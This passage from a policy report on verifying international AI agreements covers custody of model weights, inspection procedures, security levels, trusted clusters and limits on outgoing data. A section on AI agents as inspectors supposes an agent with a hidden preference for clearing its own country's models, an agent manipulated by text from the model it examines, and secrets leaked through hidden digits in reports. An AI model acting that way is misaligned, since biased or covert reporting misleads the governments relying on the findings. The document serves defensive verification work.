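3. Couriers from both sides take the encrypted drives to the laboratory. A network transfer would be faster, but the receiving machine would need an outside connection.
4. The laboratory keeps the drives in an air-gapped room, where no computer has a link to an outside network. Any equipment that enters the room stays there.
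5. Two people approve and attend every session. A tamper-evident log records who opened the weights, when they did so and which program they ran.
6. A reviewer checks each result before it leaves the room, and an output limit caps the total.
7. On a fixed date the holders destroy their key shares. Technicians then erase the drives and shred them while the developer's representatives watch.

The key can be split among three holders so that any two can recover it. A computer treats the key as a number and draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each holder receives a different point on the line, away from the axis. Any two holders can use their points to reconstruct the line and find the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key.

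Choosing who holds the key shares is harder. If nobody can open the weights without the developer's share, the developer can end the investigation by withholding it. The shares could instead go to the inspecting body, the home state and a third state, with any two shares enough to open the weights. The home state would then have to accept that the other two holders could do so over its objection.

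Encryption protects the weights in transit and in storage, but the laboratory has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator with enough access could then copy them, unless the hardware keeps them encrypted in memory, as a secure enclave is meant to. Controls on people and equipment therefore matter at least as much as protecting the encryption key.

Some of those controls are routine. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists approval by a second employee for access to weights, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. For outside testers, Hurel and colleagues recommend staff screening, credentials that expire automatically, a duty to destroy data, and a check of the tester's own security before access begins. The advice hardest to reconcile with a custody transfer is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which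 suggests that sensitive training and usage data could stay in the owner's jurisdiction. A copy of the weights sent to a foreign laboratory would leave that jurisdiction.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Technicians can show convincingly that they have destroyed a particular drive. They can also test whether a device's memory has been erased, without destroying the device. They fill it with as many random bytes as it can hold, then have it compute a hash of all those bytes combined with a fresh random number. A device that still held the weights would not have room for all the random bytes, so it could not compute the correct hash.

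That test covers only one device, and it works only if the checker knows the device's true capacity. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original cannot reveal whether somebody has copied it. To prove that no copy survives, the body would have to account for every storage device in the world, including memory cards the size of a fingernail, which can now hold 2 terabytes.

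Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because nuclear material cannot be copied. They can weigh what is left and compare it with the records, and any missing plutonium must be somewhere else. A laboratory holding model weights can at most offer an unbroken record showing which devices entered the room, that none of them left, and what data went out. If the log has a gap of one night, the laboratory cannot later prove that no copy was taken that night.

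A signed promise is much weaker than such a history. In 2015 Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users. Facebook demanded that the data be deleted and received written certificates of deletion. In March 2018 it suspended Cambridge Analytica, citing reports that some of the data still existed.

### Laboratories for uranium and nerve agents

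Inspectorates already take sensitive evidence away from the sites they inspect. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and works with about two dozen others belonging to member states, including the United States, Russia, France and Japan. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and take several samples from the same place. The agency labels the samples with codes before sending them out, so that analysts do not know which country they came from. It can send duplicates to different laboratories and keep spares.

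The OPCW has a laboratory near The Hague, but relies on designated national laboratories for most off-site analysis. These laboratories must regularly pass tests on mixtures whose contents they do not know. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two of them must analyse any sample that goes off site, and the inspected state may keep a portion of it. The OPCW can also add its own control samples unannounced.

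The controls became controversial in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then cited what he called confidential findings from one of them, the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, which had detected traces of another chemical agent, BZ. The OPCW's director-general said that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The quality check had worked, but Russia, which had a stake in the case, had obtained a confidential result within weeks.

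Control samples would suit AI forensics well. An inspecting body could send each laboratory the suspect model along with several models whose training histories are known, then measure the error in the laboratory's estimates for the known models. This would give governments an error rate for frontier models, which published experiments on small models cannot provide.

Codes would work less well for models than for swabs, which don't carry the name of the plant they came from. An analyst with a working model can compare its answers with those of public services and often tell whose it is. An unreleased model would be harder to recognise, though its architecture and patterns in its answers might still reveal whose it is.

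The comparison with physical samples fails when laboratories need to share the material. Two laboratories can each take half of a chemical sample, and analysis uses some of it up, whereas each laboratory that runs a model needs a complete copy, which testing does not consume. Replication by three laboratories therefore creates three more places from which the model could be stolen.

For a few tests, the body could imitate a split sample by giving each laboratory only some of the model's layers. The eigenvalue comparison that helps to trace ancestry works one layer at a time, so three laboratories could each examine a third of the model, and none could run it. Researchers would have to confirm that a third is enough. Laboratories that colluded could also reassemble the model. Tests that need the model's answers or token probabilities would still require a complete copy.

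Home states may object on principle to handing over a copy of the weights, just as the United States refused to let even chemical samples leave the country.

### The five security levels

The best-known framework for protecting model weights defines five security levels according to the attackers each should usually defeat (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for the report.

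| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
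| SL4 | Leading state intelligence services in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND offered these as rough benchmarks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether limiting the rate of outgoing data was worthwhile. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

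Developers have improved their security since then, though outsiders must rely on estimates and company disclosures. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group trying to make SL5 possible, guessed in *Security* in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. Attack Surface AI's 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

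Anthropic says it has implemented its own standard, ASL-3. In February 2026 the company wrote that ASL-3 covers non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders more generally. By August Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand nation-state attackers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closed off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

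Plans for higher levels are mostly conditional. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection from SL2 to SL4 as models become more capable, but AI Lab Watch objects that it gives no details and that the levels are only recommendations. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for the American government to lead a national effort to reach SL5. Even with such an effort, the buildings and hardware would need years of planning.

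An international laboratory that held the weights of a leading model would need SL5 security, because rival intelligence services would make it a top-priority target. More funding would do little to help it meet some of the requirements. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret compartmented information, and for hardware from an extremely reliable supplier. An inspectorate with American and Chinese members would have no vetting agency that both countries trust, and probably no chip supplier that both trust either.

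Another difficulty is that an inspector with a copy of the weights clearly meets Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated insider", which includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them.

### How much risk a second copy adds

RAND warned that excellent security is no help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Suppose that thieves have a 10 per cent chance in a given year of stealing a model from its developer and a 2 per cent chance of stealing it from the laboratory. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

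1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8 per cent

If a developer had reduced its own risk to 1 per cent, the same laboratory would raise the total to about 3 per cent, and three such laboratories would raise it to nearly 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why transferring custody would increase risk proportionally most for the developers that guard their models best.

Past leaks of copies given to outsiders are a reason for concern. In 2024 RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The certain case followed Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers. The other involved a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither group of recipients worked under controls close to those above, so these cases are better evidence about careless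 sharing than about a guarded laboratory.

Outside access can also go wrong at a company with a large security team. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained the weights.

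### Attacks on the inspectorates

Spies have already targeted organisations similar to an AI inspectorate. On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. Three days later, Dutch officers caught them in The Hague. They had parked a hired car at a hotel beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The boot contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks, with an antenna hidden under a coat and pointed at the building.

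The OPCW was then dealing with the Salisbury poisoning and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Dutch government expelled the men and, that October, made the operation public. It said they had also planned to travel to the laboratory in Spiez and had train tickets to Switzerland. Russia denied attacking the organisation and called the trip routine.

An air-gapped room would resist this method, since it has no wireless network to break into. But the officers' travel plans suggest that an attacker will try each laboratory in a network and needs only one of them to be weak. The host country's intelligence service stopped the operation, with British help. An AI inspectorate would similarly depend on its host for protection, but the host's own spies would be well placed to break in.

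The IAEA has lost information too. In November 2012 hackers calling themselves Parastoo published contact details for more than a hundred experts, taken from an old server that the agency said it had already shut down. In a more serious case, the agency reported in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran, a country under inspection, had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

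None of these incidents involved a file as large as a frontier model. Large files are harder to steal, but size offers less protection against a trusted employee with a memory card.

### Staff from rival states

Governments have often lent experts to inspectorates because the necessary skills are rare. The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on these experts, which made it easier for intelligence services to use the commission. Its successor put inspectors on the UN payroll instead. The OPCW also employs its inspectors directly, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them from taking instructions from any government.

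Inspectors on a UN salary still have ties to home. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years of service, so most eventually need another job, often with their own government or one of its laboratories. An intelligence service can also pressure an inspector's relatives or place an agent under a false identity. In 2022, Dutch authorities said they had stopped a GRU officer posing as a Brazilian from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court.

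Recruiting inspectors is especially awkward for AI because so many of the people who understand frontier models come from the United States or China. An inspectorate that excluded both nationalities would lose much of the expertise it needed. It could instead include both and require an American and a Chinese analyst to attend each session together, since each would have good reason to stop the other from copying the weights. Pairing would not stop either from remembering how the model worked, and RAND later warned that such insights can leak through conversations and glimpses of a screen.

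The same rivals would want seats on the governing board. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board selects the director general, who oversees the recruitment of inspectors. If an AI agency copied this structure, the governments with the most to gain from leaked weights would help choose the person responsible for keeping them secure.

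### What a developer could do after a leak

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so that member states cannot control them through their own judges. The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, providing that the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by members of its secretariat. The director-general can discipline an employee and, in a serious case, waive that person's immunity. A special commission handles disputes over breaches, but it serves only states and the organisation, not companies.

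The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement leaves claims for most kinds of damage to international law, and those claims are between the agency and the state. A developer would therefore have to persuade its government to act, and then prove where the leak came from. The American law that lets chemical companies sue their own government is probably the best existing remedy, but few governments would want to pay damages for a frontier model.

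An agreement could at least make the source of a leak easier to find. The developer could rearrange the model's internal units differently for each laboratory without changing the model's answers. Inspectors would first check the original's hash, then watch the rearrangement. If the weights later appeared online, the arrangement would identify the laboratory. A competent thief could rearrange the units again before using or publishing the model, so this would mainly catch careless leakers.

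The parties could also pay into a compensation fund in advance, with an independent panel to decide claims. This would help a company that lost sales, but the home state's loss would be strategic. Harack and colleagues observe that in agreements to transfer knowledge or resources, the sender has to find the risk of misuse tolerable, and that better verification is likely to change that only a little.

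### The case for accepting the risk

Supporters of custody transfer can point out that an inspectorate's laboratory could protect weights more easily than a developer in one respect, because it has no customers. A developer has to keep its model online for millions of users and let many employees work on it, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf measures could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps weights completely isolated except where a company needs them for production. A laboratory with a few dozen staff could keep them isolated all the time. It might therefore be safer than the company it was inspecting, although the extra copy would still add to the total risk.

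Developers already let other organisations host their models, so the weights of a valuable model do not always stay with the company that made it. Anthropic's February risk report lists services on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and versions on Amazon's secret and top-secret government clouds. But those hosts are American companies, under contracts that American courts can enforce, and they do not employ foreign inspectors. A home state can trust that arrangement and still reasonably refuse to send a copy to an international body in Vienna or The Hague.

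The best argument for custody is that it would make findings of compliance more credible. If a state says that its developer has complied, its rivals will want evidence that neither the developer nor the state could have manipulated. Independent laboratories that can repeat any test without a company technician present provide more such evidence than any supervised visit. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more transparency as they come to see AI as more dangerous. An arrangement that looks impossible now might therefore become acceptable after a serious accident.

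However, most known forensic tests need only a way to run programs on the weights, as Casper and colleagues observed about auditing. Custody makes those tests more convenient and harder to obstruct, but it makes few new tests possible. A mistaken transfer is also harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. Inspectors without a copy can return with a better test if the developer has been required to preserve the model, but a government whose best model has leaked cannot recover it. No developer yet claims to be able to withstand an attack by a state, so transferring custody of a current frontier model is hard to justify when the parties are rivals.

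Handing a copy to an international body becomes more reasonable as a model ages. A treaty could require the developer to deposit a hash of the weights immediately and preserve the weights themselves, then hand over a copy a year or two later, once newer models had reduced the model's commercial value. Inspectors could use the copy to recheck earlier findings and to build a reference collection for testing whether one model was derived from another. The delay would make custody much less useful for stopping a violation in progress, and an old model without safeguards could still help someone cause harm.

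## Analysing the weights on site

If a home state will not let a copy of the weights leave, inspectors can analyse them where they are held. They could work on the developer's own machines, which is quick to arrange but leaves the party under suspicion in charge of the equipment. They could instead bring their own computers to a site that both sides guard. This would make the results more credible, but nobody has yet built such a site for a closed frontier model.

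### Working on the developer's machines

The developer already has the accelerators, the model's code and staff who know how to run both, so inspectors could probably begin within days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested that inspectors interview a developer's staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. A forensic team would also want to test the weights, for instance by counting the parameters or measuring how well the model predicts a suspect text. These tests run as well on the developer's accelerators as in an outside laboratory, provided that nobody has tampered with the machines.

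Tampering with the software would be easiest. An inspector's program usually relies on other software to load the weights, and a large developer often has its own version of that software. Suppose that a model's training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the treaty threshold is 10²⁵. If the loading software hid a quarter of the active parameters, the usual formula would give 9 × 10²⁴, and the developer would appear to have complied. Inspectors could test the machine on a public model of known size, which would expose a crude alteration but not software that changes the results only for the suspect model.

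Inspectors can check an untrusted machine's arithmetic with a much smaller computer of their own. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If an accelerator says that A times B equals C, the inspectors can pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and check whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time, so after 20 random choices the chance of missing the error is below one in a million. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in 1977. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, while 20 checks take about 1.2 × 10¹⁰. The inspectors would have to allow for rounding, and the check can't show that A contains the real weights. Because the small computer has to read the weights, the developer would want it to remain on site after the inspection.

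The developer can also delay the inspectors, because it decides when a machine is free and how quickly a technician fixes a fault. An outsider will struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. If the machine records every command, the developer can work out what the inspectors suspect and prepare an explanation before they ask for one.

Inspectors may see a lot that has nothing to do with their question. A list of folders can reveal the names of unreleased models and the sources of training data. Comments in the code may explain why engineers abandoned one method for another. An inspector can remember all this without copying a file, so even a developer with nothing to hide about its training run has reason to limit what inspectors see.

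### Managed access in chemical and nuclear inspections

Chemical and nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem through managed access, in which the two sides agree on limits that protect unrelated secrets. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Under those rules, a challenge inspection goes roughly as follows:

1. The accusing state names the site and describes the suspected violation. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The team may not include nationals of either state.
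2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state starts recording which vehicles leave the site.
3. If the inspected state objects to the requested boundary, it proposes a wider one. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the wider boundary stands.
4. Staff at the site brief the inspectors and may point out equipment, documents or areas that they consider sensitive and irrelevant. The inspectors then write a plan.
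5. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see in each place. The state must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
6. The state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose a random selection of buildings to enter.
7. Where the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is hiding has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

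The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider adequate, and may not keep irrelevant material. The state can take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is less detailed. The agency normally gives 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, though two hours can be enough for a building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. If it has found an inconsistency, it usually lets the state explain before asking for access. Inspectors may then look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine some records. The state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, and can tell the agency in advance where it expects to do so. Managed access must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the place has no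 undeclared nuclear material or activity. The agency reports its activities there to the state within 60 days.

Most of these measures have a plausible equivalent for AI models.

| Measure in a chemical inspection | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Covering unrelated equipment | Hiding file names, code comments and folders for other models |
| Limiting analysis to listed chemicals | Running only agreed programs that return agreed kinds of result |
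| Entering a random selection of buildings | Letting inspectors choose layers, checkpoints or servers at random |
| Admitting a single inspector to a sensitive area | Letting one analyst read the code while colleagues see only results |
| Partly lifting a cover | Opening one disputed file under supervision |

The chemical timetable would be dangerous, however, because a developer could delete or alter many files in 108 hours. The chemical rules also exempt people leaving the site, and their personal cars, from inspection. That is reasonable when the evidence is a stock of nerve agent, but a memory card with 2 terabytes of weights fits in a pocket. An AI agreement would have to require that storage be frozen and network traffic logged as soon as the developer received notice, and that people be searched as they left the site.

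Part of a model is also harder to hide from inspectors than part of a chemical plant. The arrangement of a model's layers and sub-networks may be a trade secret, but inspectors need it to count the active parameters. If a program does the counting instead, the inspectors have to trust the program and the machine it runs on.

Chemical companies worried about trade secrets too. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, concluded that inspections involved an unavoidable trade-off between gathering enough information and protecting secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. An AI developer could prepare by storing each model's weights and training records apart from unrelated research. This would cost little compared with training the model and would also help ordinary security.

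Managed access has been used less than its lengthy rules might suggest, since no state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari study a database covering 33 arms control treaties and argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. They therefore propose that anomalies in computer use trigger inspections automatically. No government would then have to make an accusation, but a badly chosen trigger could lead to laboratory inspections based on faulty meter readings.

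### How American courts handle secret training data

More recently, American courts hearing copyright cases have let plaintiffs' lawyers and experts examine AI developers' secret material under tight restrictions. A New York court allowed examination of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room disconnected from the internet, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training* (2025).

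In the same dispute, in which the *New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties agreed on detailed terms for inspecting training data. A magistrate judge approved the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024). Four months later, Anthropic and a group of authors suing it submitted similar terms to a California court in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025).

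| Term | Newspapers and OpenAI (approved October 2024) | Authors and Anthropic (proposed February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Training data | Training data and source code |
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco offices or a secure place it chooses | Anthropic's San Francisco offices or a secure place it chooses |
| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, with automated searches around the clock on request | 9:00 to 5:00 on business days |
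| Computer | Secured laptop connected to the machine that holds the data | Secured computer with no internet access, with Python and common data-analysis packages |
| Visitors' own software | Seven days ahead, with OpenAI's approval | Five days ahead, unless Anthropic objects |
| Notes | May include statistics such as match scores, but no copied data and no encryption | May identify particular files, but no copied data |
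| Requests for extracts | OpenAI produces them or objects within seven business days | Anthropic produces them or objects within five business days |
| Supervision | From outside the room, only to prevent recording, copying or transmission | The same |

Visitors have to identify themselves in advance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their phones and drives outside. They can take notes on a separate computer and copy them out at the end of the day while the developer's staff watch. Under the New York terms, they also have an unmonitored room nearby with internet access, where they can discuss what they have found.

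Many forensic tests would fit these terms well, because their results are statistics that an analyst could write in a notebook. Investigations that change direction would go slowly. An analyst who needed a new tool after each of six findings could spend six weeks waiting for OpenAI to install the tools, unless it agreed to act faster. If OpenAI rejects a request, the visitors can ask a judge to decide. In March 2026 the magistrate judge in the newspapers' case ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. International inspectors would have no judge to ask unless their agreement provided for one.

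Neither set of terms covers model weights or has to deal with espionage by a state. An American lawyer who smuggled out training data could lose the right to practise, whereas a rival government might promote an inspector for doing the same on its behalf.

The New York case also shows what can go wrong when the party under investigation runs the computers. OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers) running on its own equipment. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes a letter from the newspapers' lawyers, which said that OpenAI's engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November 2024. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to repeat weeks of work at considerable expense, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a change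 to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

Even an accident like this could ruin the investigation in a treaty dispute, because the accusing state would assume sabotage. Inspectors should at least be able to hash their results every evening and lock a second copy in a safe that neither side can open alone.

Courts have also had to decide who may see confidential material. In a case that artists brought against Stability AI and other image-generation companies, the plaintiffs wanted to show such material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist who develops tools to protect artists' work from AI training. The companies objected that those tools put Zhao in "functional competition" with their models. According to internetcases, the court barred Zhao from seeing the material even though he was an academic and not a commercial competitor. Another judge upheld the decision in August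 2025 (*Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). An inspecting body would constantly face the same objection, because almost anyone qualified to examine a frontier model has built models, attacked them or advised someone who has.

### How American spies used the Iraq inspections

Home states have a better reason than trade secrets to distrust inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. From 1993 it also installed cameras, and its monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. Inspectors at first drove to the sites to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

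The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, according to Gellman's *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (*Washington Post*, 1999). They had hidden antennas in the stations that could intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The signals had military value but generally nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman's anonymous sources said that Washington did not tell UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the spying. The CIA did notify their American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way.

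American officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Butler reportedly told associates that if the story was true, "Rolf Ekeus and I have been played for suckers, haven't we?" Ekeus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd.

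For years, Iraq had said that the inspectors were spies, and Washington had dismissed this as propaganda. The report made the complaint look at least partly right. Iraq had already shut UNSCOM out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, but the report strengthened calls to abolish the commission, as Russia already wanted. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel urged UNSCOM to use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, joined Butler and Ekeus in warning that charges of spying could make future arms control agreements harder to verify. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

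Putting inspectors on the UN payroll would not have prevented this operation. The antennas were inside equipment that UNSCOM wanted and Iraq had accepted. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians had repeated chances to find them and failed. An AI developer that lets inspectors bring in a rack of computers should therefore expect to miss hidden devices too. It can protect itself better by controlling what comes out of the room than by trying to prove that the computers are harmless.

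### A site that both sides guard

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, mostly at the RAND Corporation, describe a "trusted cluster", a facility built on this principle. The inspecting body supplies, secures and runs the computers. Someone the developer trusts controls an outer room around them, including every cable and exit. Baker and colleagues have in mind a small cluster away from the developer's data centre, but the same division of duties would work on the developer's campus or anywhere else in the home state, so the weights need not cross a border.

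The inspecting body would buy its equipment from suppliers it trusts and install it in the inner room. Both sides would check the hash of the weight file, and the developer's staff would then load the weights through a connection that carries data only inwards. Analysts would run their tests while an escort from the developer's side checked that the screens showed only what they should. Results would leave through one outgoing connection that the developer controlled. The outer room might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because computers can leak information through electromagnetic signals. Guards would search the analysts for storage devices when they left.

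The developer can't change the results without getting at computers that the inspectors guard, and the inspectors can't take the model without getting past the developer's guards. A bribed guard could still let something out, but a developer already runs that risk in its own data centre. The developer's side could also cut the power or refuse to release a result, but the inspectors would know.

It is harder to decide how much the developer should know about the tests. If it knows exactly what the inspectors will run, it can predict what a legitimate result should look like and block anything else, but it can also train the model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system for experts to attack and keeping others confidential. For forensic analysis, the two sides could agree on the form of each result, such as one number between 0 and 1, while the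 inspectors kept their test texts secret until the developer could no longer change the weights.

The inspectors also need suitable chips. A developer writes its code for particular accelerators, and if the inspectors buy the same kind, a hidden fault in the design could distort their results. They could ask the developer to convert its code for chips from another manufacturer and compare the answers. They could also imitate the developer's chips in software on machines they trust, but one expert told Baker's team that the code would run about 10,000 times slower, at which rate a one-hour test would take more than a year.

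### How much data may leave the room

An output limit caps how much data the outgoing connection can carry. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights may be easier to protect than most secrets because the files are so large. If W is the size of the weights and R is the amount that may leave each day, the time needed to smuggle them out is

T = W / R

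For 2 terabytes and a limit of 1 megabyte a day, this gives

T = (2 × 10¹² bytes) / (10⁶ bytes a day) = 2 million days, or about 5,500 years

A thief could round the weights first and accept a slightly worse model. Cutting them from 16 bits each to four would reduce the time to about 1,400 years. Even if someone found a way to compress the file to a hundredth of its original size, the theft would take 55 years.

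| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 5,500 years |
| The weights rounded to four bits | 500 gigabytes | 1,400 years |
| A 1,000-word description of a training method | 6 kilobytes | 9 minutes |
| One paragraph | 1 kilobyte | 86 seconds |

A megabyte holds about 170,000 words of English, so this limit does almost nothing to protect know-how. A year's allowance could also hold enough of the model's answers to help someone train a model to imitate it.

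Forensic findings are usually much smaller than a megabyte. An eigenvalue profile with one four-byte number for each of 100 layers takes up 400 bytes. Token probabilities for a million tokens would take up about 2 megabytes, but a program can calculate the test result inside the room and release only that. A few kilobytes would probably be enough for the findings of a whole inspection, if analysts could fix faulty programs inside the room without sending anything out.

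The developer can restrict the content of results as well as their volume. A result with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and an estimate of training computation that falls into one of 16 bands carries at most four. Answers still add up if analysts can choose each question after seeing the last answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, which could be enough to identify a secret setting in a training recipe. Someone could also hide a message in the last digits of a number. A ten-digit result can hold about 33 bits, but a finding rarely needs more than the first two or three digits, so rounding the results would remove most of that space.

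All of this applies only to data sent over the cable. Someone could walk out with a memory card holding as much data as the cable would carry in 5,500 years, so the limit depends on searching people as they leave.

### Fixed tests, human analysts or AI analysts

The safest way to keep analysts from learning secrets is to automate the analysis fully. Both sides could agree on a fixed set of programs, read the code in advance and let it produce a verdict without anyone seeing the intermediate results. But the programmers would have to foresee every file format and every trick, and a developer could study the code for weaknesses. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly, as the method of estimating training data from rounding damage did within a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change on cycles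 of 6 to 24 months.

Human analysts can follow up an odd result with a test that nobody planned. To do so they need to see intermediate results, which they will remember after they leave. Baker and colleagues suggest strictly limiting how much information the analysts receive, and mention Harack and colleagues' idea of physically isolating analysts who volunteer for it. A trade secret about training can stay valuable for months, so the isolation might have to last that long. Recruiting analysts would be difficult even without isolation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

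An AI agent could design new tests as a person does, and the operators could wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Agents have since become much better at long technical tasks, so the harder question now is whether both governments would trust the same agent. An agent from an American or Chinese developer might have a hidden preference for clearing models from its own country. The model under examination could also produce text that manipulates the agent. Even if its memory were wiped, the agent could leak secrets through its final report, so the report would have to follow a fixed form.

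Wiping the agent's memory may destroy the record of how it reached its conclusion, and a government is unlikely to accept an accusation without that record. The two sides could keep the agent's log encrypted in a safe on the site and open it only if someone disputed the finding. Human analysts would then have to read the log, but they could do so inside the guarded room.

A sensible inspection would probably start with fixed tests, then use an agent to investigate any unexplained results. This follows the chemical inspectors' rule of starting with the least intrusive method. Analysts should rehearse the whole procedure on control models, including some that broke an imaginary rule, before anyone uses it to accuse a state.

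### What is missing, what it would cost and who objects

Baker and colleagues list building small, jointly secured clusters among the remaining tasks. They also want teams of attackers to test the designs. As of early 2025, most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that would enforce or verify rules on AI chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware.

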